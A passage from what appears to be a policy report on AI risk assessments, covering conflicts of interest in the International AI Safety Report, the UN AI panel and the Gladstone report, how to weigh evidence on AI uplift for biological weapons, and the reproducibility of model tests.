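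The chair has unusually wide powers. According to DSIT's *International Resource* (2025), a procurement notice from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, he sets the final scope and selects the writers and senior advisers. He also manages the drafting, reviews the text and leads in promoting the finished report to policymakers and the media. The department paid for the work through a £720,000 contract with Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, and did not invite other bids. It had paid Mila £200,000 for the first report, according to DSIT's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024).

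The department held no competition because it reasoned that the writers had to answer to the chair, and would do so most directly if his own institute hired them. This makes sense as management, but it means that the person who chose the team had also founded the organisation that received the money. Officials assessed conflicts of interest, as procurement law requires, but have not published the assessment. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) recounts that a member of the House of Lords asked for the assessment or at least a summary. The minister answered that the law requires only confirmation that an assessment took place.

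Governments have much less power in this arrangement than the chair does. Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated someone to an advisory panel, which gave only technical feedback. The writers used this feedback where they thought it appropriate and jointly had full discretion over the content, so no government could remove a sentence it disliked. Companies had no more power than governments. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed a draft, as did more than two dozen civil society groups, but no writer lists a large AI company as an affiliation.

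The weakness of this arrangement is that it relies on the chair to pick people well. Judging by the names, Bengio picked fairly. The writing group includes Stephen Casper and Rishi Bommasani, who took opposite sides in the dispute over how much evidence AI laws need. It also includes the sceptic Sayash Kapoor, and his co-author Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser. A chair who wanted an alarming report would have been unlikely to recruit them. But the names don't show how much influence each person had, and the next chair might choose differently under the same rules.

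The secretariat is a less obvious source of influence. Nine of its 14 members worked for the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, and five worked for Mila. Much of the report concerns testing and safeguards, so the Institute was helping to run an assessment of its own kind of work. Giving the writers full discretion offers some protection, but a secretariat can still affect a report without editing the text, by setting deadlines or deciding when reviewers see a draft.

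The Institute also has a financial link to the chair. It runs the Alignment Project, a fund for safety research that had £27 million from government, industry and philanthropic partners by February 2026. One of the fund's 60 projects is at LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, and he leads it. He also sits on the fund's advisory board. According to Kahl, ministers told the Lords that LawZero would get up to £697,756 over 21 months and that the board has no part in choosing grants. They did not address a question about what interests board members had declared.

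Kahl criticises the institutions and does not accuse Bengio of anything, and nothing in these facts suggests that the grant changed the report. Procurement officials examine a contract and a grant panel examines applications, so each can do its job properly while nobody considers the roles together. A commissioner can easily fix this by asking a prospective chair for a full list of other roles and grants, including any from the commissioner itself, and publishing the list with the report.

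### The missing American nominee

The United States did not back the 2026 report, and no American nominee sat on the advisory panel. The government's refusal is not evidence of an error in the report, because under the full-discretion rule its support could not have changed the text. Researchers from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon still helped to write the report, and the leading American AI companies reviewed it.

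The refusal may still make the report harder to use in Congress. A member who dislikes a finding can point out that the American government withheld its support, and most listeners will not know how little that support would have involved. A commissioner who wants to inform a particular legislature should therefore try to have that legislature, or its research office, nominate a reviewer early. Legislators will find it harder to call the report foreign if their own nominee has seen the drafts.

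### Forty members and no rulebook

The UN gave states more say over who sits on its panel. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (August 2025) created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence. According to the UN's *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered an open call. UN bodies reviewed the candidates, the Secretary-General proposed 40, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three years. No country may have more than two members. In March the members elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs.

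This process gives the Panel a legitimacy that a British minister could not confer. It also exposed the Panel to political disputes from the start. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reported that, when the Assembly made the appointments, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert whom Russia had nominated.

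States specified much less about how the Panel would work. Oweke, in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, describes the founding resolution as vague "out of political expediency". Oweke had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, so this is an insider's account, though not a neutral one. Developing countries wanted governments to give the Panel some administrative guidance, and richer countries fiercely opposed this. The states could not agree, so they left the resolution without a process for setting the Panel's rules of procedure.

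In the older scientific panels, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and its counterpart for biodiversity, a plenary of all member states adopts rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and approval. Governments also help define the questions, and they approve the summaries for policymakers. Scientists control the evidence, but an IPCC assessment takes six or seven years. The AI panel has no plenary, so its co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs must write the rules that will apply to them.

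The Panel held its first meeting in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The speed was useful because governments were about to meet in Geneva to discuss AI. But rules on members' interests work best when members agree to them before drafting begins, and the schedule left little time to agree on rules and then draft the report.

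### The Panel's money and its members' employers

A reporter at a UN press conference told Secretary-General António Guterres that the resolution provided for the Panel only "within existing resources". But the UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, for money and in-kind help without which the Panel could not have done its work.

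The secretariat answers to the head of the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. According to Oweke, states had not wanted that office to run the secretariat and had hoped to draw on a wider group of UN agencies. Staff from several agencies take part, but the office coordinates the secretariat, and its employees also raise the funds. One sensible safeguard is that the three people who help with drafting and editing work for the UN University and answer to the Panel on content. The Panel's findings also do not need UN approval.

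The members' own jobs have attracted more attention. Oweke counts four members whose main posts are at large American technology firms. According to the biographies in the UN's *Panel Members*, they are Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Meta, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft and Silvio Savarese of Salesforce. The count leaves out other commercial ties. One member is a managing director at the Russian bank Sberbank, another co-founded the Spanish company Multiverse Computing, and a third founded Alibaba's cloud business, though he now runs a research laboratory.

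A panel can learn what company researchers know without making them authors. These researchers see how the largest models behave months before anyone else does, so a panel that didn't hear from them might miss something important. The Safety Report got company expertise through review. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), an Oxford white paper written before the resolution, had proposed an expert committee with no direct ties to industry or government.

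### Criticism of the Panel and the UN's position

A week after the preliminary report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden criticized its account of the Panel's independence. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Panel had named its donors but not the amounts they gave, the conditions they set or the split between money and in-kind support, and had not published any member's interests. The researchers stressed that none of this is evidence of capture. They also found it awkward that a body warning about the concentration of AI in a few rich countries depends on three rich governments and a fund built on technology wealth.

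Their objection to the report's priorities is more serious, because it concerns the findings. They argued that the report puts frontier AI and catastrophic risk first and covers the everyday harms of existing systems in much less depth, and that this order mirrors the research interests of some prominent members. The preliminary report does discuss jobs, children's safety, human rights and the environment, so the complaint is about emphasis. Still, Bengio and colleagues left bias and privacy out of the 2026 Safety Report partly because the UN panel would cover broader concerns. If the Panel gives bias and privacy little space, neither report will cover them properly. The Panel could answer the objection by publishing how it selected and ranked its topics.

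Tucker and colleagues made five proposals, three of which deal with methods, records of deliberation and the reporting of disagreement. They also proposed that the Panel should publish full declarations of interests for every member and set up a standing committee on conflicts, with rules for when members must withdraw. Finally, they proposed that the UN should pool its donations, so that nobody can link one government's money to one piece of work, and separate the Panel's scientific work from the secretariat. A large donor could still threaten to leave the pool, so donors would also need to commit their money for several years at a time.

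The critics also have interests, which they disclosed. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel. Tech Policy Press, the website that ran the article, has received grants from the Omidyar Network. Readers can consider those facts when they weigh the criticism, and Tucker and colleagues want them to be able to do the same with the Panel's work.

The critics overstated their case when they wrote that neither the report nor the documents on the Panel's organisation address its independence from industry or from states. The report describes each member's promise not to take instructions from any government or other source. The UN had also stated, before the criticism, that members must disclose every financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. Kahl, who presents the process as a model, adds that the UN assessed these declarations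 before it nominated anyone and agreed on remedies where necessary, including withdrawal from particular discussions.

Outsiders cannot see any of this, so a legislator has no way to know whether a Google employee stayed out of a discussion of Google's models. The UN made matters worse in its press release of 1 July by calling the members "independent of any government, company or institution" (UN, 2026). They may well serve in a personal capacity, but someone whose salary comes from Meta is not independent of Meta.

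In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts". A disclosure form that covers only employers and shareholdings would miss ties that run through a funder. An acknowledgement is of limited use to a legislator unless the UN also names the members concerned and says what it did about each of them.

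### Gladstone and the political committee

The State Department's arrangement was the simplest. Its Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation commissioned the report in October 2022, and the contract was worth $250,000. Three authors at Gladstone AI spent about a year on the report and spoke to more than 200 government employees, experts and workers at leading AI companies, according to VentureBeat's coverage of its release in March 2024.

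One of the three, Mark Beall, had been Gladstone's chief executive until shortly before. The day the report was released, he launched Americans for AI Safety, which he believed to be the first "super PAC" devoted to AI safety. A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise unlimited money to influence elections, as long as it does not coordinate its spending with candidates. Beall planned to raise millions of dollars. He praised the Gladstone report, added that "now, the real work begins", and called on Congress to pass a first law on AI.

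Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone, answered that the State Department had wanted "a neutral source of expert technical analysis". He told VentureBeat that Gladstone had taken no outside funding and had no affiliation with any organisation with a vested interest in the outcome. He said he was delighted for Beall, but that Beall ran the committee independently and Gladstone had no part in deciding when to launch it.

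Even if all of that is true, Harris addressed only the firm's money and its control over the timing, and readers also needed to know about the authors' plans. Someone who intends to campaign for AI laws has a reason to want a report that supports those laws, even without being paid. The launch doesn't show that Beall bent any finding, but it gives opponents an easy way to dismiss the whole report, including the parts his two colleagues wrote. The State Department could have prevented this with a contract clause requiring authors to disclose planned political work and to wait, perhaps for a year, before starting it.

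Other critics made weaker points. The researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt observed that another co-author, Edouard Harris, had once called the "paperclip maximizer" a deep and interesting question. The paperclip maximizer is a thought experiment in which an AI destroys the world while pursuing a trivial goal. Finding it interesting is not a conflict of interest, and a rule against it would exclude most people who know the subject. A large number of interviews doesn't guarantee balance either. Two hundred conversations can give a lopsided picture if the authors mostly chose people who were already worried, or mostly chose optimists.

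### How other bodies handle conflicts of interest

Tucker and colleagues compare the Panel with three established bodies. The IPCC, the least open of the three, keeps declarations of interest confidential and has a standing committee review them. The World Health Organization (WHO) discloses experts' interests ahead of meetings and reports. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the EU, publishes each expert's declaration form in a searchable database.

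The bodies also differ in what they do about a conflict once they know of it.

| Body | Who can see the declarations | What happens if there is a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | A standing committee | The person must resolve it or give up the role |
| WHO | WHO staff, who disclose relevant interests | The expert takes part fully, takes part in some of the work, or stays out |
| EMA | Anyone | Limits depend on the type of interest and the role; current drug company employees may not serve on its scientific committees |
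| UN panel on AI | The UN | Remedies agreed before nomination, including withdrawal where necessary |

The IPCC adopted its conflict-of-interest policy in 2011, a year after an outside review criticised it for not having one. The policy distinguishes conflicts of interest from bias. A scientist has a conflict if they or their employer could gain from the report's conclusions. A scientist who simply holds a strong view has a bias, which the IPCC handles by putting people with different views on the same team. This distinction suits AI well. Under it, Edouard Harris's interest in paperclips would be a matter of balance, and Beall's committee would be a possible conflict.

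For a report to a divided legislature, the EMA's openness is the best of these models because both parties can check a public form. A confidential committee may judge every case correctly, but a hostile reader has to trust its decisions. However, some good experts will refuse to publish their finances. The EMA accepts that loss because a drug company can make a great deal of money from a single favourable opinion, as an AI company now can.

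The EU has recruited a large panel of AI experts under strict independence rules, despite the objection that such rules cannot work because companies employ too many of the experts. The AI Act, the EU's main law on the technology, says that members of its scientific panel should be independent of any provider of AI systems, according to the text reproduced by Springlex (2025). Each member must also publish a declaration of interests. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, records that the European Commission had recruited 60 experts by June 2026, 50% more than the UN's panel has. It is harder to say whether they know as much about unreleased models as the UN's experts do.

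### What sponsorship does to results

The best evidence on sponsorship comes from medicine. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies by funding source. Industry-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked. If 50 in every 100 independent studies favoured a drug, about 64 in every 100 sponsored studies would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions, and their conclusions matched their own results less often than those of independent studies.

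On the usual checks of quality, the sponsored studies did about as well as the others at assigning patients to treatments, and somewhat better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. A reviewer who made only those checks would therefore have missed the difference. Even when their trials are well run, sponsors can get favourable results by comparing their drug with a weak rival or by leaving disappointing trials unpublished.

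Part of the gap may have a cause other than bias. Companies drop drugs that look bad early on, so the ones they pay to test in large trials may be better than average. The review compared existing studies and could not rule this out. It does show that careful methods are not enough reason to ignore who paid for a study.

The figure of 1.27 does not transfer directly to AI, where even the direction of the effect is uncertain. A drug company nearly always wants the trial to show that its drug works. An AI company wants high scores when it is selling a model and low scores when a legislature is considering a ban, possibly on the same test of biology skills. Large companies might even welcome a finding of serious danger if the resulting rules would cost smaller rivals more. Oweke argues that industry funding tilts AI research towards commercial uses and away from studies of AI's effects on society.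 This is plausible, but Oweke does not measure the size of the tilt.

The medical evidence suggests that a commissioner should look closely at how an assessment's question is set and how its conclusions are worded. In drug research, much of the room for influence lies in the choice of comparison before a study starts and in the wording of its conclusions at the end. A commissioned assessment is vulnerable at the same two stages, because a sponsor who can narrow the question or soften the summary doesn't need to interfere with the analysis.

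### Philanthropic money for AI safety

Charities that fund research on AI risk should face the same scrutiny as companies. Their staff rarely stand to get rich from a finding, but a foundation set up to prevent AI catastrophes has less reason to exist if the danger turns out to be small, and researchers who depend on its grants have to think about getting the next one. This creates a conflict of interest much like a company's, and it usually favours finding more risk.

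This affects the Safety Report more than its list of industry reviewers would suggest. Several of the writers work for non-profit groups that study advanced AI and its risks, including Apollo Research, SaferAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI. LawZero's early donors included the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful models. These organisations are legitimate and have real expertise, as does Google DeepMind. But a rule like the EU's, which covers only ties to AI providers, would apply to the Google employee and not to a researcher whose salary comes from a campaigning charity.

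On a fairer form, every author would state who has paid them or their employer over the past few years, how much, and what the payer could lose depending on the report's conclusions. Microsoft might lose sales after an alarming report, while a safety charity might lose donations after a reassuring one. The form should also cover government bodies, since the UK AI Security Institute would find it harder to defend its budget if a report concluded that testing models was pointless. No answer should automatically exclude an author, but a commissioner can use the answers to prevent people with the same stake from forming a majority, and to avoid assigning anyone the passages in which their own funder has the most to gain.

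Declarations would also help legislators judge how much weight to give two reports that agree. Bengio chaired the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir advised on the Safety Report and sit on the UN panel, whose preliminary report cites an update to the Safety Report. If both reports reach the same conclusion about a risk, their agreement is stronger evidence than one report alone, but weaker than agreement between two independent reports.

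## Selecting and weighing the evidence

Two reports with no authors in common may agree only because both rest on the same study. The conclusions of an evidence synthesis depend on which studies its writers find, which they leave out and how much they trust the rest. The claim that AI language models help novices build biological weapons shows how much these choices matter. It has influenced companies' safety measures and governments' plans for testing AI, although the research behind it was thin for years.

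To test whether AI helps would-be attackers, researchers have to measure uplift, meaning how much more people achieve with AI than without it. Attackers already have search engines, textbooks and online videos, so only the help that AI adds to those counts as marginal risk. An uplift study therefore needs a comparison group that works without AI.

### Several citations, one experiment

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a 2023 policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued that some highly capable models would be too dangerous to release for anyone to download and modify, at least at first. A writer who posts as 1a3orn then followed every citation about biological risk they could find in it and published the results on the forum LessWrong as *Propaganda or Science*.

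Many of the citations led to background material or to statements by AI companies. Only two led to research papers on the claim itself. One, an overview, called it an "open question" whether language models teach such topics better than search engines do. The other described an experiment in which three small groups of students with no scientific training asked chatbots how to cause a pandemic. The chatbots gave them relevant information, but nobody tried the same task with a search engine, so the experiment could not show that AI made the task easier.

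The policy paper cited this experiment twice. It also cited the overview and a statement from a biosecurity meeting, both of which cited the experiment. A reader counting footnotes would have found at least four apparent sources where there was one small study without a comparison group.

1a3orn also criticised a follow-up experiment from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, which again had no search-only group. A co-author replied under the post, agreeing that such a group would have made the study much more rigorous and saying the team had considered one but decided against it. The co-author also conceded that nobody could conclude from the paper that existing open models significantly raised the risk from non-experts.

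The SecureBio author still defended the main point, that future, more capable models would widen access to dangerous pathogens. They argued that a model can help even when all its facts are public, because it works like a cheap expert tutor. They declined to detail why the practical obstacles might be lower than people think, because publishing that could be dangerous.

The argument about future models is a reasonable forecast, but the experiment did not test it. 1a3orn's best point was that no study in the chain could have found that open models were safe. If an experiment would have produced the same alarming transcripts whether or not AI added danger, it is not evidence of added danger.

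The audit also had faults. 1a3orn described the policy paper as a case for banning powerful open models, but a footnote made clear that the paper did not treat existing models as too risky. 1a3orn later admitted paying too little attention to this point, but maintained that the paper was inconsistent about which models it meant. 1a3orn also suggested that a shared funder, Open Philanthropy, might have wanted these results. A commenter pointed out that Open Philanthropy had also supported the institute of a researcher who thought knowledge was not the main obstacle to making such weapons. Even so, a co-author of the policy paper called the criticism of the cited literature valid.

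### Searching by stated rules

Medical reviewers guard against selective use of evidence by writing down their method before they start. They list the databases they will search, the search terms, the dates and the rules for including a study. Usually two people apply the rules to each paper separately and then settle their disagreements. Under PRISMA, the standard reporting guideline, they also publish how many papers they dropped at each stage and why.

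For the biological weapons claim, an assessor could include any study that compares people who have AI with people who have only the internet on a task relevant to making such a weapon. That rule would exclude the student experiment. The assessor should still list it as excluded and give the reason, because legislators will have seen it cited elsewhere and may suspect that someone hid it. The assessor should also trace each remaining citation back to its data and count experiments instead of papers.

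A search also needs an end date, which can matter a great deal in a field that changes this quickly. The *International AI Safety Report* published in February 2026 used evidence published before December 2025. Two of the most informative uplift studies also appeared in February, so a legislator who relies only on the report will miss both. Short updates between editions help cover later evidence. In the 2025 edition, the chair added a note about test results that OpenAI had released after the writing ended.

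### GRADE, step by step

After selecting studies, assessors need to say how much confidence the studies deserve as a whole. The World Health Organization and many other health bodies do this with a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation).

1. The reviewers fix the question, including the people, the treatment, the comparison and the outcomes that matter.
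2. For each outcome they gather all the eligible studies and, where possible, combine the results into one estimate with a margin of error.
3. They set a starting level of confidence, which is normally "high" for randomised trials and "low" for observational studies.
4. They lower the level for any of five problems: flaws in how researchers ran the studies, unexplained disagreement between results, indirectness (the people or tasks differ from those in the question), imprecision, and signs that unwelcome results went unpublished. A serious problem costs one level and a very serious one usually costs two.
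5. They can raise the level, mostly for observational studies, if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect.
6. They publish the final level (high, moderate, low or very low) beside the estimate, with a reason for every change.

Health bodies often go on to make recommendations, weighing costs and patients' preferences as well as the evidence. An assessor who must not prescribe policy can stop after the sixth step.

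Most evidence on AI and biological weapons will receive a low grade, because researchers cannot ethically test whether volunteers can build a weapon. Assessors have to explain that a low grade means the true effect may be much larger or smaller than the estimate, since a legislator could easily misread "low-certainty evidence" as "low risk".

### How the Safety Report chose its sources

The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* relied on its writers' judgement instead of a grading system. It committed to citing only high-quality sources and listed six indicators of quality. A good source makes an original contribution, engages fully and accurately with earlier work, discusses objections in good faith, explains its methods, admits its limitations, and has influenced other scientists. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) had made the same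 commitment. The introduction to the 2026 edition does not repeat the list.

Most of these indicators are sensible, but influence is a poor guide to quality. As far as 1a3orn could tell, the student experiment was the most-cited paper on its subject, so it would have scored well for influence. Originality can also mislead, because a legislator may need a study that repeats an earlier one. None of the indicators directly measures whether a study's design could answer the question. Two careful writers could apply all six and choose different sources, and readers could not tell why without a list of rejected papers.

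Relying on judgement has advantages in a young field. If the writers had accepted only peer-reviewed randomised trials, they would have had almost nothing to say about biological weapons. Such a rule would also have excluded the two 2026 studies, which appeared as preprints (papers posted before journal review). A preprint with a registered plan and a comparison group is better evidence than a journal article with neither.

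Assessors should record which version of a preprint they used, because authors can revise a preprint at any time. After critics objected to SecureBio's follow-up experiment, the team posted a new version in November 2023, in which they wrote that extra training on virology papers had not really changed the model's behaviour. 1a3orn could find no experiment in the paper that tested this.

A commissioned assessment would probably do best to search as widely as the Safety Report did, and then grade the evidence for each important claim as health reviewers do. The indicators apply to one source at a time, but legislators need to know how well all the sources together support a claim.

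### What a small trial can show

Uplift studies are expensive, so most have been small, and people on both sides easily misreport small studies. Suppose researchers give 40 novices the internet and another 40 the internet plus an AI model. Four people in the first group complete a laboratory task, and eight in the second. The success rate is 10 per cent without AI and 20 per cent with it, a difference of 10 percentage points. The standard error of that difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is

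√(0.1 × 0.9 / 40 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 40) ≈ 0.079, or 7.9 points.

The 95 per cent interval runs 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about −5 to 25 points. An opponent of regulation could truthfully say that the trial found no proven effect, and a supporter that the risk may have doubled. Legislators need to hear both claims, because the results fit anything from a slight fall in success to a very large rise.

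A trial of this size would miss a real rise from 10 to 20 per cent about three times in four. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it (researchers call this 80 per cent power), the number of people in each group would have to be

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) / 0.1² ≈ 196.

That is about 200 people per group, or five times as many as in the example.

Small trials are still useful if reviewers combine them properly. If five teams each ran this trial and got the same result, a reviewer who counted verdicts would report that none of the five trials found a significant effect. A reviewer who pooled the data would find that 20 of 200 people succeeded without AI and 40 of 200 with it. That is a difference of 10 percentage points, with an interval from about 3 to 17 points, which is clear evidence of uplift.

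### The studies of 2024 and the 2025 reviews

Researchers added the missing comparison group in 2024. The table shows how *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) summarised the early studies.

| Study | Participants | Internet-only comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student experiment, 2023 | 9 to 12 | No | Authors saw potential for uplift |
| RAND, 2024 | 45, with varied expertise | Yes | No statistically significant uplift |
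| OpenAI, 2024 | 100, half with biology PhDs | Yes | No statistically significant uplift |
| Anthropic, on its Claude 3 model, 2024 | Not stated | Yes | "Minor uplift", significance unclear |

RAND, an American research organisation, randomly assigned teams to plan an attack with or without a language model and scored the plans. Because RAND scored teams rather than individuals, its 45 participants produced far fewer than 45 separate results. The three studies from 2024 were also less independent than they look, because the consultancy Gryphon Scientific was involved in all of them.

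Peppin and colleagues concluded that the language models then available did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack, compared with the internet alone. The group included Stephen Casper and Rishi Bommasani, as well as employees of the AI developers Cohere and Mistral. Their conclusion was too strong, because the studies had not proved any uplift but were too small to rule out a worrying amount. Peppin and colleagues also wrote that every study with an internet comparison had found an increase that was not statistically significant, although their own summary listed the significance of Anthropic's result as unclear.

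Their stronger argument was that information is only one part of making a weapon. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and then has to release the weapon successfully. None of the studies in the table tested whether AI helps with laboratory work, so even a large uplift in planning would have left the overall risk uncertain.

Four months later, a review by another group gave a different impression. An October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said preliminary evaluations indicated that AI could soon help people develop biological weapons, though it called the evidence "limited and contested". Newer models probably explain part of the change. The choice of sources may also have contributed, because the update drew on companies' own evaluations, while Peppin and colleagues gave most weight to comparisons with the internet.

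That December, Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, went further and argued that models from 2024 could already guide a motivated user. Their evidence included conversations in which three models gave accurate guidance on a virology procedure. They also questioned the common belief that hands-on skill is a strong barrier. The conversations are good evidence of what a model can explain, but they don't measure how much more a novice would achieve with that explanation than with a search engine. 1a3orn had found the same gap in the student experiment. RAND published both this paper and the 2024 study that found no significant uplift, so an assessor cannot cite "RAND" alone for either view.

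### Two trials with different answers

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the first large laboratory trial, run by Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models. Participants worked for eight weeks, without human guidance, on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

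Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The 95 per cent interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

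Other results favoured AI. People who had it did better on four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, more people with AI reached the step than people without it. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the result they had promised to report.

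An advocate could find support for almost any position in this trial. On the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of participants succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The difference becomes significant if the analysis covers only people who attended nearly every session. An assessor should lead with the outcome that the researchers registered in advance and present the other results as tentative evidence.

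The second study tested knowledge instead of laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, and reported that those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with AI beat the experts, who worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

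The design was weaker than Active Site's because the researchers randomly assigned only 47 of the participants, while the other ten alternated between working with and without AI. The headline figure of 4.16 is probably not a simple ratio of average scores, since Zhang and colleagues put the largest gain on any single test at about fourfold. If it is a ratio of odds, it could represent a rise from 20 to 51 per cent correct, which is only about two and a half times as many right answers. An assessor should find out which kind of ratio it is before a legislator quotes it as "four times".

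These two studies are compatible, because AI can help a novice answer questions about biology without making the novice much better at laboratory work. Under GRADE, reviewers would treat knowledge and laboratory success as separate outcomes and grade the evidence for each.

In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), who work at SecureBio and RAND, looked for the reason in Active Site's records. On one task, Hong and colleagues had recorded 56 people with AI as requesting the right materials, but only 12 of them (21 per cent) finished, which suggested that most had failed for lack of practical skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many had also requested wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked, so the success rate at the practical stage may have been as high as 41 per cent. The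 AI models had often given wrong advice, and models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes.

The reanalysis weakens the reassuring interpretation of the trial, that the need for practical skill protects the public however good the models become. But the 29 people who planned correctly may have been the most capable participants. The newer models' better answers also show only what those models can advise, and it would take another trial to show what novices would do with the advice. SecureBio staff worked on the 2023 experiments, Zhang's study and this reanalysis, so an assessor should not count the three as wholly independent.

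A reviewer using GRADE might start the laboratory evidence at "high", lower it one level because the tasks and models differ from those a real attacker would use today, and lower it one or two more for imprecision, leaving it at "low" or "very low". The evidence on knowledge might also end at "low", because randomisation was incomplete and answering test questions is very different from building a weapon. More participants would make the laboratory results more precise but would do little to strengthen the evidence on knowledge. Legislators could use a sentence like this: "AI models from mid-2025 greatly helped novices answer difficult biology questions, but it is uncertain whether they helped in the laboratory, and nobody has run a comparable trial with current models."

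### Developers' own reports

AI companies often have the only evidence about their newest models, and they decide how much of it to publish. The UN panel warned that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. Tucker and colleagues also argued that the panel's claims about what AI can do nevertheless relied heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them, including test scores, and that the panel did not explain how it corrected for this.

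The panel was right to use this evidence, since ignoring it would have left the report out of date. But because the panel had called self-assessment a weakness, it should have told readers how much it trusted each result. Assessors can do this by stating who ran a test, whether outsiders saw the data, and which result would have benefited the company. The last of these is not always obvious, as the evidence on sponsorship showed.

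Assessors also need to check that a company's report concerns the claim in question. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". This is important evidence that trained people may try to misuse AI, but it provides very little evidence about novices. A policy paper that cited it for the claim about novices would repeat the mistake that 1a3orn found in 2023.

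### Evidence too dangerous to publish

Some researchers say their best evidence would help an attacker if they released it. In 2023 Anthropic reported that biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours testing its models. The company concluded that models without safeguards could speed up the misuse of biology, and that the effect was probably small but growing. It did not publish the data. 1a3orn considered this more than zero evidence but far too little to support a law, because nobody outside the company could check how it had reached its conclusion.

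A SecureBio employee replied that people in the field base their views partly on information they cannot share. The employee admitted that if someone misreads a secret example, nobody else can correct them. 1a3orn answered that people who want laws passed on secret evidence must be above reproach, and that they should say what would prove them wrong and pay trusted critics to examine their work.

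A legislature can ask a few reviewers with security clearance, including at least one known sceptic, to read the withheld material and grade it the same way as the public studies. The reviewers can then publish the number of participants, the comparison group and the results, none of which would help anyone make a weapon.

Active Site's trial shows how much researchers can safely release. A board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the risks before authorising publication, and the paper still gives the design and success rates in full. However, two of the trial's funders, one of them the AI industry body Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative on the board. A legislature should keep funders out of this decision, because a funder that dislikes a result could call it too dangerous to publish.

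The assessors should then grade the claim twice, once with the secret evidence and once without it. If the grades are the same, legislators can debate the claim using public studies alone. If they differ, the assessors should disclose this in the report, because legislators would be relying on the word of the few people who have seen the secret evidence.

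## Making test results repeatable

Legislators have to take a test result on trust unless another team can repeat the test. Repeating an AI test is difficult because the score depends on many settings besides the model. Two careful teams can also get different scores by chance, so assessors need to know how large a difference should concern them.

### What another team needs

To repeat a test, a team needs the exact version of the model, the prompts, the tools and software used with the model, the number of attempts, the scoring rules and the test items. A change in any of these can alter the score.

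Even a simple prompt can change a model's test score. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on maths problems with a prompt from its developer, Z.ai. The prompt told the model to write an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score, but gave no mathematical help. Scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

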